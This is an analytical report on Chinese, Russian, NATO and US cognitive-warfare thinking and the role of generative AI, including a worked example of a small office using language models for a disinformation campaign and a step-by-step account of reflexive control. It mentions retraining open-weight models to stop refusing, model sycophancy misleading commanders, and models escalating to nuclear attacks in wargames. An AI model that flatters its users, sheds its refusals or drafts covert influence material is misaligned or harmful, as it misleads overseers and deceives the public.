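# Cognitive warfare doctrine and generative AI in China, Russia, NATO and the United States

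## What cognitive warfare, doctrine and generative AI mean

Cognitive warfare is the military name for sustained efforts to gain advantage over an opponent by changing how people on the other side perceive, reason and decide. The targets may be soldiers, commanders, ministers or voters, in peacetime or in war. China, Russia, the United States and NATO each have their own terms and definitions for it. Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video on request, and military writers in all four now discuss what these models will add to cognitive warfare.

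Several older terms are related to cognitive warfare. Propaganda is the broadest. *Cognitive Warfare in Historical Perspective* (Marsili, 2025) adopts a standard definition of it as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions and steer behaviour for the propagandist's own ends, in war or peace. Psychological operations are planned military communications, aimed at an audience that superiors have approved, in support of a military or political objective. A typical example is a leaflet that tells surrounded troops how to surrender. In NATO, information operations are a staff function that advises commanders and coordinates information activities, though Western militaries in the 1990s also used the term for electronic warfare, deception and attacks on computer networks. Cyber operations act on computers and networks. They can have a purely physical aim, such as breaking into a port's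 systems to stop the cranes, or a cognitive one, such as stealing a minister's letters in order to publish them.

Proponents of cognitive warfare say it includes all of these. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future forces, describes it as a combination of cyber, information, psychological and social engineering capabilities (social engineering means tricking people into giving up access or information). *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (Krewson, 2025), written by the concept's designer, treats psychological and information operations as tools of cognitive warfare and counts machine cognition among its targets, alongside human minds.

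*Cognitive Warfare*, a research report from NATO's chief scientist, lists five differences between cognitive warfare and the older activities. Attackers may use any means, without necessarily knowing what change in behaviour will follow. They need not aim at a specific audience or objective. The problem is neither purely military nor tied to a mission, the purpose is often to create chaos short of armed conflict, and many separate actions together make up the attack. Most of these differences describe the absence of rules like those for NATO's own psychological operations, which need an approved audience and a set objective. The list therefore helps distinguish cognitive warfare from what NATO itself does. It is less useful for distinguishing a Russian campaign of 2026 from a Soviet one of 1976, because NATO's rules didn't bind Soviet campaigns either.

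### Whether it is new

Critics of the term "cognitive warfare" complain that it renames an old practice. Matt Armstrong, in a critique that reappeared in Small Wars Journal as *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test* (2026), calls its novelty a false narrative and points out that Americans already knew this kind of non-military aggression at the start of the Cold War. Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer who wrote the Army's concept for "information advantage", argues similarly in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* that psychological operations applied to conventional war look almost exactly like what people now call cognitive warfare. But he thinks the argument over novelty is largely a distraction, because a new label lets the military avoid asking why its earlier influence programmes failed.

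Proponents concede much of this. Krewson and NATO's chief scientist both write that cognitive warfare is not new. They think the technology is now faster and reaches further, and that more is known about the brain.

Jeremiah Lumbaca, a retired US special forces soldier who teaches irregular warfare, describes trying to convince veterans of psychological operations that cognitive warfare is new in Small Wars Journal's *What Teaching Cognitive Warfare Taught Me About Cognitive Warfare* (2026). They told him they had been doing versions of it for decades by studying a target, crafting content to exploit what they learned, and delivering it through channels the target trusted. Lumbaca replied that an AI system can generate thousands of individually tailored messages at once, which no human unit can do. He also argued that older operations tried to change what people think, whereas long exposure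 to a manipulated information environment might change how they think.

The claim about mechanism is the weaker of the two. It goes back to the NATO-linked writer François du Cluzel. Frank Hoffman, the scholar best known for the idea of hybrid warfare, wrote in Small Wars Journal in November 2025 that it is unclear whether the distinction is valid or useful. Lumbaca himself concedes a lot on this point. The brain research he relies on is real, but none of it was conducted on military adversaries, and the evidence does not support the assumptions needed to get from social media's effects on adolescents to making an enemy commander's judgement fail. A special operations officer also pointed out to him that a commander whose judgement has failed might escalate rather than freeze or hand over to a deputy.

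The claim about scale is stronger, though it is hard to reconcile with NATO's list of differences. If cognitive warfare doesn't have to target anyone in particular, precise tailoring can hardly be its defining feature.

*Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads*, a 2026 article in Small Wars Journal, defines cognitive warfare to include biology, which is another way to separate it from psychological operations. The article counts drugs that alter judgement, directed energy that disrupts the brain and gene editing as cognitive weapons, alongside disinformation. Psychological operations units use none of the first three, so the distinction is real. But language models are relevant to a smaller share of cognitive warfare when it is defined this broadly.

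Žilinčík (2026), in *Cognitive warfare*, objects to the word "warfare". Drawing on strategic theory, he argues that war requires violence from both sides, and that information aggression is better understood as attempted subversion, which works through particular emotions such as fear or anger. Some defenders of the term answer that Russia and China define war broadly too. He replies that a rival's broad definition is a poor reason to adopt one, and that calling information aggression warfare leads planners to expect digital messages to produce the kind of results that usually only force has delivered.

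The complaint that cognitive warfare is nothing new seems right about the aim and most of the methods. Marsili traces the practice from wartime leaflets and radio to social media, and finds that the scale, speed and personalisation are new. That claim is about the cost and quantity of particular kinds of work, so one can examine it task by task without settling what to call the whole.

### Doctrine and other kinds of evidence

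Much of what outsiders know about cognitive warfare comes from military texts, which differ greatly in authority. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), the alliance's top-level manual, defines doctrine as "the fundamental principles by which military forces guide their actions". Doctrine is authoritative but leaves room for judgement. A concept comes earlier. It proposes a solution to a problem that doctrine does not solve or solves poorly, and the alliance then tests that solution by experiment. Successful concepts should become doctrine, but many concepts will not, which the manual describes as healthy and compares to hypotheses failing under scrutiny. Saying that NATO has a concept for cognitive warfare is therefore a weaker claim than saying it has a doctrine.

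The table ranks seven kinds of text by authority, from the most binding down.

| Kind of text | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Binding publication (doctrine, policy, regulation) | The institution has agreed how its forces should act | Whether the forces have the means, or follow the guidance |
| Approved concept | The leadership wants a problem solved and backs a candidate answer | Whether the answer works or will become doctrine |
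| Committee report | What legislators worry about and will press a ministry to do | What the armed forces themselves plan |
| Official newspaper | Which ideas the leadership lets its press promote | Whether anyone has turned an idea into an order |
| Journal article | Which ideas circulate among officers and scholars | Whether their superiors agree |
| Tender | What a unit wants to buy, sometimes with a price and a date | Whether the supplier delivered, or the unit used the product |
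| Leaked company file | What a contractor built, planned or told its customers | Whether the customer ordered it, or the sales talk is true |

Ranking the sources by how close they are to action nearly reverses the order. A tender offers money for a specific thing, and a leaked file may describe a working system that no published doctrine mentions. Manuals also go out of date. According to NATO's own manual, the gap between editions is often too long to capture changes in policy and lessons from experience. If a manual doesn't mention language models, that is therefore only weak evidence that a force is not using them.

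The chief scientist's report on cognitive warfare carries his foreword and NATO's name, but also a disclaimer that it does not represent the official position of NATO or any member government. Krewson's article carries a similar disclaimer, although she designed the concept she writes about. Both are informed opinion and belong with the journal articles. In the United States, instructions in a congressional committee report do not legally bind the Pentagon, but officials generally treat them as a mandate. Committee reports can also provide evidence of weakness. *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* cites a Senate committee's finding that the Pentagon lacks both the strategic clarity and the capability for an effective cognitive warfare campaign.

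None of these texts proves a state's intentions on its own. An officer who describes a rival's methods may be warning against them, proposing to copy them or arguing for a bigger budget, and quite possibly all three. The evidence of intent is much stronger when an authoritative text, a purchase and an observed operation all support the same conclusion.

### The AI terms

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. It can then write, translate, summarise and sort text, and converse in many languages, but what it writes can be wrong even when it is fluent.

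An AI agent is a language model given a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a place to run code or an account login. It plans steps, carries them out and adjusts to the results with little supervision.

Synthetic media are images, voices and videos that a model generates. A deepfake, the best-known kind, shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that hosts a closed model can refuse a request, keep a record of it and shut the customer's account. Nobody can do this when an open-weight model runs on the user's own computers, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

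### Five stages of an influence operation

An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort to change the beliefs or behaviour of a chosen audience. It has five stages: collecting data, profiling the audience, producing content, distributing it and measuring the result. *Cognitive Warfare* (Rushing, Hersch and Xu, 2026) gives a similar list: an attacker must be able to reach the audience, craft the message, amplify it and adapt when defenders respond.

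A language model would help, for example, a government office of six people that wants to turn opinion in Portugal, Greece and Finland against a joint naval exercise in the autumn. Suppose two of the six read Portuguese, one reads Greek and nobody reads Finnish.

**Collecting data.** Ordinary software could copy public posts and local news long before language models existed, but the office didn't have enough people to read them. A model can now translate fifty thousand comments and sort them by complaint overnight, and the office learns that Portuguese fishermen fear closed waters, Greek dockers resent unpaid overtime and Finnish islanders dislike the noise. Private data is harder to get. Krewson imagines an attacker who reads heart rates from smartwatches and sends messages when the target is stressed or tired. That attacker first has to steal or buy the data, or break into the platform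 that holds it, and a model's language skills don't help much with any of that.

**Profiling the audience.** Analysts' time used to limit how many people an office could profile. A small office could describe a few groups, such as men over fifty in fishing towns, and perhaps study a handful of important individuals closely. With a generative model, it can produce a written profile of each of eight thousand commenters. It is unclear how accurate these profiles are. Each may be a guess based on a dozen posts, nobody will check all eight thousand, and the model could easily classify a sarcastic Finnish commenter as a supporter.

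**Producing content.** Generative AI changes this task most clearly. Good writers in the target's language were scarce and slow, and offices that saved effort by pasting the same text everywhere were easy to catch. Suppose an office wants three arguments in three languages, with 40 versions of each, for a total of 360 posts. At ten minutes a post, human writers would need 60 hours, and the office might not find any who write Finnish. A model can draft all the posts in minutes and add pictures and a voice-over. Checking them at perhaps a minute each would still take six hours, and nobody in the office can read the third that are in Finnish. A second model could check them, but it might well miss the same errors as the first.

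**Distribution.** Accounts that people trust were scarce before language models and still are. A model can keep up an invented personality for months and answer replies in good Finnish at any hour. An agent can run many such accounts without a person at each keyboard, so running them takes much less labour. But a new account starts with no followers, the platform may delete it, and 360 posts achieve nothing if only other fake accounts read them. The office might do better to pay a popular Greek fishing blogger, as it would have done ten years ago.

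It was and still is hard to know whether a message changed anyone's mind. Rushing and colleagues point out that views, shares and reach measure how far a message travelled, not whether it damaged anyone's judgement. Livieratos goes further, arguing that an enemy's decisions in war have such tangled causes that it is effectively impossible to tell how much any one message contributed. He links this difficulty to funding. Congress cut the US military's information operations budget by 74 per cent between 2009 and 2015. Lumbaca takes the cut as proof that a programme ends when nobody can show success, but Livieratos reports that Congress had narrower objections, namely that these were not proper military roles and that the spending was hard to track.

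A model can speed up part of the job by reading every reply, sorting the angry from the persuaded, and suggesting which of the forty versions to send out again. But suppose Finnish support for the exercise falls by four points in September, in the same week that a navy ship collides with a ferry. To separate the effect of its posts from that of the collision, the office would need a comparable group of Finns who never saw the posts, which a covert campaign on open platforms rarely has.

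## What Chinese military writers want from language models

In 2003, nearly two decades before ChatGPT, the Communist Party's leadership approved new regulations on political work in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The regulations listed three wartime tasks, known as the "three warfares". Public opinion warfare uses the media to build support for China at home and abroad. Psychological warfare tries to frighten or demoralise enemy troops and the civilians behind them. Legal warfare uses domestic and international law to justify China's actions and argue that the other side is in the wrong. In *中共對我國認知作戰*, a study of China's operations against Taiwan published in a Taiwanese army journal, Liu Chia-chieh (2025) counts the three warfares among Beijing's long-standing methods and describes how short videos and other new media now extend them.

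Cognitive domain operations, a later and broader concept, treats the mind as a domain of warfare alongside land, sea, air and space. In 2017 Major General He Fuchu forecast that the human brain would "become a new combat space" (quoted in Landoni, *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited*). The three warfares were a branch of political work, but PLA authors now write about information as part of a domain of operations, in terms of reconnaissance, targets and ammunition.

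The third idea is intelligentized warfare, in which AI is used throughout command, weapons, intelligence and influence. Chinese texts present it as the last of three overlapping phases of modernisation. As RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) explains, mechanization supplies modern weapons, informatization connects them and digitises their data, and intelligentization uses AI to manage that data and speed up decisions. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that Xi Jinping urged the PLA to move faster towards the third phase in his speech to the 2017 Party Congress. Hot Air's *The future of China's cognitive warfare* (2022) lists cognitive warfare as one of the four main features of intelligentized warfare, alongside greater information processing, rapid decisions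 and swarms.

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Chinese military writers could fit it into two existing concepts: cognitive domain operations, where a language model could write to the enemy's population, and intelligentized warfare, where it could help the PLA's own commanders understand a battle and decide faster. They use the same word for cognition, *renzhi*, in both contexts, so an article with "cognitive" in its title may have nothing to do with propaganda.

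### What PLA media made of ChatGPT

Josh Baughman, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, surveyed PLA media in 2023. His sources generally agreed that AI would inevitably play a role in war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*. He sorted their proposals for generative AI into seven uses: human-machine interaction, decision-making, network warfare, the cognitive domain, logistics, space and training.

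The proposals for the cognitive domain started with imitating real people. A model given enough of an officer's or official's writing can copy the style, so an operator could fabricate plausible messages from that person. A model can also tailor content to individual readers and produce false reports, pictures and videos in larger quantities than any human staff could. The stated political aims were to discredit a government, divide its society and turn the public against it.

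Quantity mattered because the PLA was short of people for this work. Chinese military researchers "routinely complain" about staffing, according to a RAND report that The Washington Times (2023) covered. The report concluded that generative AI would let the PLA "manipulate social media with human-quality content, at scale", which it had never been able to do.

Baughman also found that the writers worried about data, optimisation and trust. A model needs good military data, but much of what an army knows is secret or badly organised. Somebody has to adapt a general-purpose model to military tasks. Commanders also have to trust answers when they can't inspect the reasoning behind them.

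Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, made a more systematic count in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). He went through all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, published in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Of these, 132 discussed military AI, but only 14 of those, about one in nine, were on cognitive domain operations. He counted 40 on decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons and ten on battlefield awareness.

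In those articles, language models analyse public opinion, extract what is important and write disinformation based on it. The writers modelled this on Western online advertising. A shop can use a customer's browsing and purchase history to choose a suitable advertisement, and an operator with similar data could choose a suitable message. Takagi also reports discussion of recommendation algorithms that would put deepfakes on the target's own devices. His summary includes the phrase "malicious narratives". It would be odd for an officer to describe his own side's work that way, so some of the writers may have been describing what they expected from an enemy.

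### Academy papers, generals and DeepSeek

By 2024 researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute, were making similar proposals in technical papers. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) cites academy experts who wanted generative AI to produce media content, support strategic influence campaigns and undermine an adversary's morale.

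The best-documented model with academy involvement, ChatBIT, instead answers questions on military subjects. Zhang Huaping, Li and colleagues (2024) describe it in *大语言模型驱动的开源情报认知*. Two of the six researchers work at the academy and the others at civilian universities. The "cognition" in the title means an analyst's understanding of open-source intelligence. The researchers complained that existing models invented facts so often that nobody could use their output directly for intelligence. They retrained Llama-13B, an open-weight model from the US company Meta, on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected. ChatBIT then beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on every measure they reported. But those measures compare the wording of an answer with that of a reference answer. A model can score well on them and still get a date or a name wrong, so the scores don't show that ChatBIT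 had stopped inventing facts.

Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District is among the more senior officers to have written on the subject. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* cites his view that language models could serve cognitive warfare. This seems to have been a side interest, since the passages of his 2024 writing that Wang and colleagues quote are about "instant kills", quicker decisions and swarms of cheap unmanned vehicles that overwhelm defences.

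Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, both of the PLA's National Defence University, wrote about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human intelligence, in PLA Daily on 21 January 2025. Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They treated language models as a representative form of artificial general intelligence. They argued that a machine with a command of language can build intimate relationships with people, change their perceptions and make it hard for them to tell what is real, and that someone malicious could then control a population's will to fight. They mentioned deepfakes, falsified battlefield conditions and opinion shaped before a conflict begins, and asked whether the definition of war still had to include force.

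Much of the article is a warning, though. Rong and Hu cited American wargaming research in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They doubted that people could supervise a machine more intelligent than themselves, and concluded that AI must remain under human control. They did not propose a way to use any of this against Taiwan or the United States.

That same week the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model, which gave the PLA a strong domestic alternative to Llama. The Chinese government publicly backed DeepSeek soon afterwards, according to Wang Hsiu-wen's *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探*, a chapter from a Taiwanese defence institute. By July 2025, Chinese companies had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, so the PLA had many domestic models to choose from. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the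 PLA and its suppliers had very likely built intelligence tools on models including DeepSeek's, and that they probably favoured versions specially trained for intelligence tasks.

By late 2026, more uses were known. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The committees found that the PLA was seeking servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, and exploring AI for attack exercises on simulated networks and for medical records. It had also looked into running several Chinese models on isolated internal networks for software development and AI agents. The summary doesn't list propaganda among the uses, but the committees were interested in cyber security, so we can infer little from its absence.

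There is less public evidence on agents in the cognitive domain. The pseudonymous security blogger Krypt3ia (2026), in *China's cognitive war machine*, describes Chinese military papers on systems that would collect information about a population, identify psychological characteristics, write tailored messages, monitor the response and use the results to shape the next round. Such a system would join all five stages of an influence operation into one loop involving few people. A blogger's summary is weak evidence of what the papers propose in detail, but the idea is close to the advertising methods discussed in PLA Daily in 2023. The loop would also have the usual weakness in measurement, since an agent that could measure clicks but not changes in opinion would optimise for clicks.

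### Whose cognition

Several prominent texts of 2026 use cognitive terms mainly to describe the PLA's own decisions. The American air campaign against Iran, in which US forces used AI to help with planning, made the subject more urgent. In April, a commentary in the PLA's press argued that the war had shown AI's "strategic value" and that AI-driven warfare was at a turning point, according to a South China Morning Post summary circulated by Loosley (2026, *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"*). The commentary also said that the PLA's embrace of AI was inevitable and necessary.

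Xi took up the theme in July at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. Varma (2026), citing the official news agency, reports in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* that Xi asked for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for an "intelligent military system". The quoted remarks cover networks, training and combat capability, but not influence.

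In August, *China Military Science*, the leading Chinese defence journal, published an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wrote that cognitive warfare would be the basis of advanced combat capability, in contrast to the traditional physical sphere. According to *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the article, Zhu wanted the PLA to gather huge amounts of combat data, have algorithms draw up the best plans, automate decisions in real time and stay ahead of the enemy's awareness of the situation. He was describing a contest between opposing headquarters to understand the situation and decide first, though his sentence about cognitive warfare sounds like a commitment to mass manipulation when quoted alone.

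PLA Daily gave the fullest account of this kind in November. Zhang Guangshan and Meng (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, argue that intelligentized war changes how commanders think, and that people should judge quality while machines handle quantity. Officers used to piece together a picture from scraps of intelligence, but now they have far too much of it, so the machine's main job is to remove noise. Since the situation keeps changing, the commander should stop looking for the best plan and ask the system for a range of workable ones, each with its current odds and costs. He can also have a large model compare his situation with past wars and exercises, which lets every officer consult the experience of a few gifted generals.

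Only one of Zhang and Meng's examples comes close to targeting the enemy's mind. They write that algorithms could identify the personal traits in an opponent's command style from masses of communications data. Anyone who wanted to manipulate that commander would need such a profile, but they present it as part of building a better picture of the battlefield.

### Doubts about the machines

In June 2026 a PLA Daily article warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. This comes partly from training, because people who rate a model's answers often prefer ones that agree with them, and the model learns to give more of those. The article called sycophancy a "severe threat" to command, according to Liu Zhen in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*.

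A commander who already favours one landing beach might ask a model to assess it. If the model lists reasons in its favour and gives little space to the alternatives, he might take this as independent confirmation. The PLA Daily author feared that such "information cocoons" would spread through intelligence assessment and wargaming as well as command. They would be just as damaging in influence work. A propaganda officer convinced that Taiwanese voters are close to giving up could easily get a model to support this view, and then to write forty posts based on it.

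Wang and colleagues found wider doubts in more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, published between January 2024 and July 2025. The writers worried that data was scarce, that algorithms were inadequate, that commanders understood too little about AI, and that AI would give an enemy new openings, such as hidden backdoors. Writers in Takagi's sample from 2023 had more basic complaints about language models. They said that ChatGPT only predicts the next word, that it can give random answers on military subjects missing from its training data, and that an enemy might contaminate that data.

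The two studies disagree about what the PLA overlooks. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of uncontrolled AI, escalation or political instability, and suggest that these may be blind spots. Takagi found PLA Daily authors worrying about weapons that slip out of control, unintended first strikes and crises that move too fast for politicians, and concluded that the PLA was deeply aware of AI's dangers. The studies probably differ because they drew on different sources. Accidental war is a natural subject for a newspaper's theory pages, but not for an engineer's paper on an algorithm for drone formations. Rong and Hu's article, published within the period RAND studied, clearly expresses the worry that RAND found little of.

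Some PLA authors know the objections but persist. Takagi found one argument based on early twentieth-century London, which had 300,000 horses and no solution to their manure until the motor car made the problem irrelevant. New forms of war might do the same for the problems that AI can't solve today. PLA Daily also prints the opposite view. Its October 2026 article *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms") points out that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons transformed war only after armies changed their organisation, tactics and command.

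PLA Daily has long held to the official position that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the newspaper may no longer be able to maintain it.

### The Party's own difficulty

A language model is useful for influence because it can write from any point of view. To pass as a Taiwanese student or an American veteran, it has to express convincingly what such a person thinks of the Communist Party. The same ability is a political risk in China. Since August 2023 the country's rules for public generative AI services have required output to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned content that incites the subversion of state power.

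Developers can censor a model by filtering its training data, training it to refuse, or blocking its answers afterwards. Filtering harms influence work most, because a model trained on few of the arguments made by the Party's critics will be poor at imitating or rebutting them. Blocking harms it least, since an operator with access to the model can remove the block. The PLA can therefore avoid some of the problem by running a less restricted model on a closed network. But someone has to authorise officers to use a model that will criticise Xi fluently on request, and the officers who check its output have careers to protect. An operation may need a frank analysis of why Taiwanese voters distrust Beijing, but forwarding one to a superior may be unwise. FPRI, a US think tank, argues more broadly that political blind spots undermine China's use of AI for cognitive warfare (FPRI, 2025).

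Synthetic media already cause the PLA trouble at home. In June 2026 an official PLA media account exposed invented stories about the military, vulgar AI-made videos of service members and smears of public figures connected with the armed forces. Global Times' *PLA media exposes AI-generated military disinformation with online accounts penalized* (2026) reports penalties for the accounts that spread them. Ordinary internet users, not a foreign army, were behind the false stories.

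PLA authors mostly ask how to win at cognitive warfare, but two civilian scholars in Beijing expect generative AI to deepen division between states and raise the risk of conflict. Jia and Wang Dong (2025), in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, argue that the technology makes many kinds of international actor better at cognitive warfare. They also argue that the false material it produces can evolve quickly, exceed what people could write themselves, and pollute shared information for a long time.

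### A programme or a collection of ideas

Some Western analysts read the Chinese texts as a programme the PLA is carrying out. Defense One reports Zeng's remark that models could serve cognitive warfare, then states that generative AI tools "enable" the PLA to craft disinformation suited to its context. FPRI refers to a homegrown Chinese "cognitive warfare doctrine". The Washington Times (2024) covered a report on Li Bicheng, whom it describes as China's leading military researcher on information warfare. According to the report, Li is leading the PLA towards AI-run networks of automated accounts, including propaganda bots, follower bots and "roadblock bots", to influence opinion abroad and in China.

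Evidence supports this reading. Weakening an opponent's morale has been an official aim since 2003, and the shortage of staff gives the PLA a practical reason to automate. The Washington Times reports that Spamouflage, an online propaganda operation it links to the PLA, has used ChatGPT. The PLA has issued tenders for tools to generate and detect deepfakes, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, and leaked files from the contractor GoLaxy describe an AI propaganda system. However, "doctrine" is too strong a word for the proposals to use language models, which come from newspaper articles and research papers rather than from binding regulations, as the three warfares do.

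Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, is more sceptical of the most ambitious ideas, judging that intimidating elites and directly manipulating senior decision-makers "remain largely theoretical". He bases this on PLA Daily's theory essays from 2023 and 2024, which mostly discuss practical uses such as decision support and unmanned weapons. When they discuss the cognitive domain, they focus mainly on persuading large numbers of people. He acknowledges that Chinese influence operations exist, citing Taiwanese officials who reported a sharp rise in disinformation and bot activity in 2025.

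His evidence has limits too. A secret plan to manipulate Taiwan's president would probably not appear in a newspaper that any foreign analyst can read, and his sample ends before the release of DeepSeek's R1. RAND's study doesn't support his view, because it can't show how much the PLA cares about influence. It found the PLA's attention on kill chains (the steps from finding a target to destroying it) and on logistics, but Wang and colleagues chose those subjects because earlier research had already covered generative AI in cognitive warfare. They expect the PLA to use more advanced AI for cognitive operations in future.

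The two readings are easier to reconcile if mass persuasion is treated separately from the manipulation of leaders. For mass persuasion, official aims, research, tenders and observed operations are consistent with one another, and a language model supplies the cheap writing that the PLA lacked. Leaders are much harder to target because they are few, guarded and served by their own intelligence services, so ten thousand more posts would hardly affect them. An attacker would need private data and a channel the leader trusts, and a language model provides neither. Takagi's scepticism seems right about leaders, even allowing for the weakness of newspapers as a source.

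Landoni argues that PLA writers emphasise the brain itself more than NATO does. He acknowledges that NATO's chief scientist also gives neuroscience a notable role, but finds that NATO focuses mainly on information, while the PLA treats the brain as an organ to read, enhance or degrade. He cites military universities that have reportedly steered drones with neural signals, and the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, where researchers have recorded brain activity and experimented with implants in primates. Some in the PLA once dismissed these ideas as the work of a few enthusiasts recycling abandoned American concepts.

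Landoni shows that the interest is real and that institutions support it. His comparison with NATO is less well supported, because he sets a wide range of Chinese research against a single NATO report and counts neither side's publications. Takagi's count doesn't settle the comparison either. The PLA Daily articles he read mention brain-computer interfaces, but the methods he describes from them are mostly deepfakes, social media and targeted messages.

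Language models could matter more for cognitive modelling than for implants. In cognitive modelling, PLA researchers try to simulate how a particular target would interpret a message and how it would affect his behaviour. They could test a thousand drafts on a model playing a Taiwanese conscript before showing one to a real conscript. Landoni cites an earlier RAND study which found that China's abilities in cognitive modelling were uncertain and might still be limited. A simulated conscript would also be prone to the fault that PLA Daily described in June, because a model that tends to produce answers its user likes may well indicate that the propaganda is working even if it isn't.

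## What Russian military writers say about AI and the mental sphere

Russian military theorists had detailed ideas about manipulating an opponent's mind long before they could use language models to try them. The broadest is information confrontation (*informatsionnoe protivoborstvo*), a continuous struggle over information in peace and war. It combines technical attacks on computers, networks and communications with psychological influence on what people believe and decide.

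Thomas (2019), in *Russian Military Thought*, quotes a 2011 defence ministry document whose definition of "information war" includes both technical and psychological attacks. In such a war, states damage each other's information systems and critical structures, and undermine each other's political, economic and social systems. They also run mass psychological campaigns to destabilise the other state's society and government, and try to force that state into decisions that serve its opponent.

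The halves can overlap in a single email. In 2012, supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny received emails offering instructions for a rally against Putin. The attachment installed malware that overwrote their files and eventually crashed their computers. The attack was technical, but it depended on knowing what a Navalny supporter would want to open.

### Mental war

"Mental war" is a newer term for the most ambitious kind of psychological attack. Andrei Ilnitsky, then an adviser to the defence minister, popularised it in 2021, first in a magazine interview and then in *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), the defence ministry's leading theoretical journal. He argued that conventional war destroys an enemy's troops, cyber war destroys its infrastructure, and mental war destroys a society's sense of identity. In his view, the damage may appear only a generation later, when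 it is too late to repair. Ilnitsky thought the West was already waging mental war on Russia.

Such a war targets the mental sphere, meaning the values, beliefs and identity that underlie people's opinions on particular subjects. An attack on it would try to convince people that all ministers take bribes and that voting can't change this, rather than just discredit one minister with a false story about a bribe.

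In *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security Logic* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Anna Varfolomeeva, who studies Russian information operations, traces the idea through several 2023 articles in *Voennaya Mysl*. The articles repeatedly argue that shared values let a society mobilise in a crisis, so whoever shapes those values controls something more durable than territory. Three serving officers wrote that cognitive warfare aims at "undermining trust in any social processes, phenomena, and state institutions". Another article was about training future officers to resist foreign psychological influence.

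Varfolomeeva reads the three officers' sentence as describing what Russia wants to do abroad. It could just as well describe what the officers think the West is doing to Russia, which would fit better with the article on officer training. Some of the Chinese articles in PLA Daily have the same ambiguity. Varfolomeeva is more cautious elsewhere, and leaves open whether Russia deliberately erodes other societies' shared values or merely exploits their erosion.

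She also calls this body of writing a doctrine, although most of it is non-binding journal articles. The 2014 Military Doctrine, which is binding, lists information activity that undermines Russians' "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions", especially among the young, as a danger to the country's military security.

### How much of this concerns generative AI

Very little Russian doctrinal text discusses AI and the mental sphere. Western analysts usually cite four official documents: the information security doctrines of 2000 and 2016, the defence ministry's 2011 paper and the 2014 Military Doctrine. The most recent of these predates ChatGPT by about six years. Varfolomeeva writes that Russia's generals developed their ideas before large language models existed.

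The 2023 articles could have discussed language models, but the passages she quotes are about trust and worldview. Unlike Takagi, who counted PLA Daily articles that mention military AI, she doesn't count how many of the journal's articles mention generative AI, so it's unclear how often Russian officers write about it.

A round table at the Army-2024 forum, an arms fair and conference, was advertised as a discussion of how digital technologies, including AI, can shape society's perception of the war in Ukraine, according to a study by the British think tank RUSI summarised in The Geopost's *The role of artificial intelligence* (2025). But a conference session does not establish doctrine, and analysts have mostly had to infer how language models would fit into Russia's well-developed military theory of influence.

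### Reflexive control, step by step

Reflexive control is the part of the theory most concerned with method. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre defined it in 1967 as a process of transferring the bases for a decision from one opponent to another, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare*. The victim does his own reasoning but reaches a conclusion that his opponent has prepared.

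Reflexive control usually involves deception, but the planner starts from the decision he wants the opponent to make and works back to what the opponent would have to believe to make it. It is called reflexive because each side's picture of the situation includes the other's. A general, for example, has a picture of how his opponent sees the battlefield, including what the opponent thinks of him. A Russian definition from 2011, translated by Thomas, explicitly includes modeling the enemy's impression of the planner.

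Suppose a general wants to cross a river at a southern ford at dawn on Thursday. His opponent has one reserve brigade halfway between the ford and a bridge to the north, four hours' march from each.

The general's staff first model the opponent. They learn that he trusts his own drones most, intercepted radio traffic next and local residents' posts least. He lost a bridge last year because he moved too late. He also thinks the general is cautious and would want a proper bridge for his tanks.

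The staff then choose the decision they want the opponent to make, which is an order on Wednesday evening sending the whole brigade north. It has to be this specific because an opponent who is merely confused may leave the brigade where it is, only four hours from the ford.

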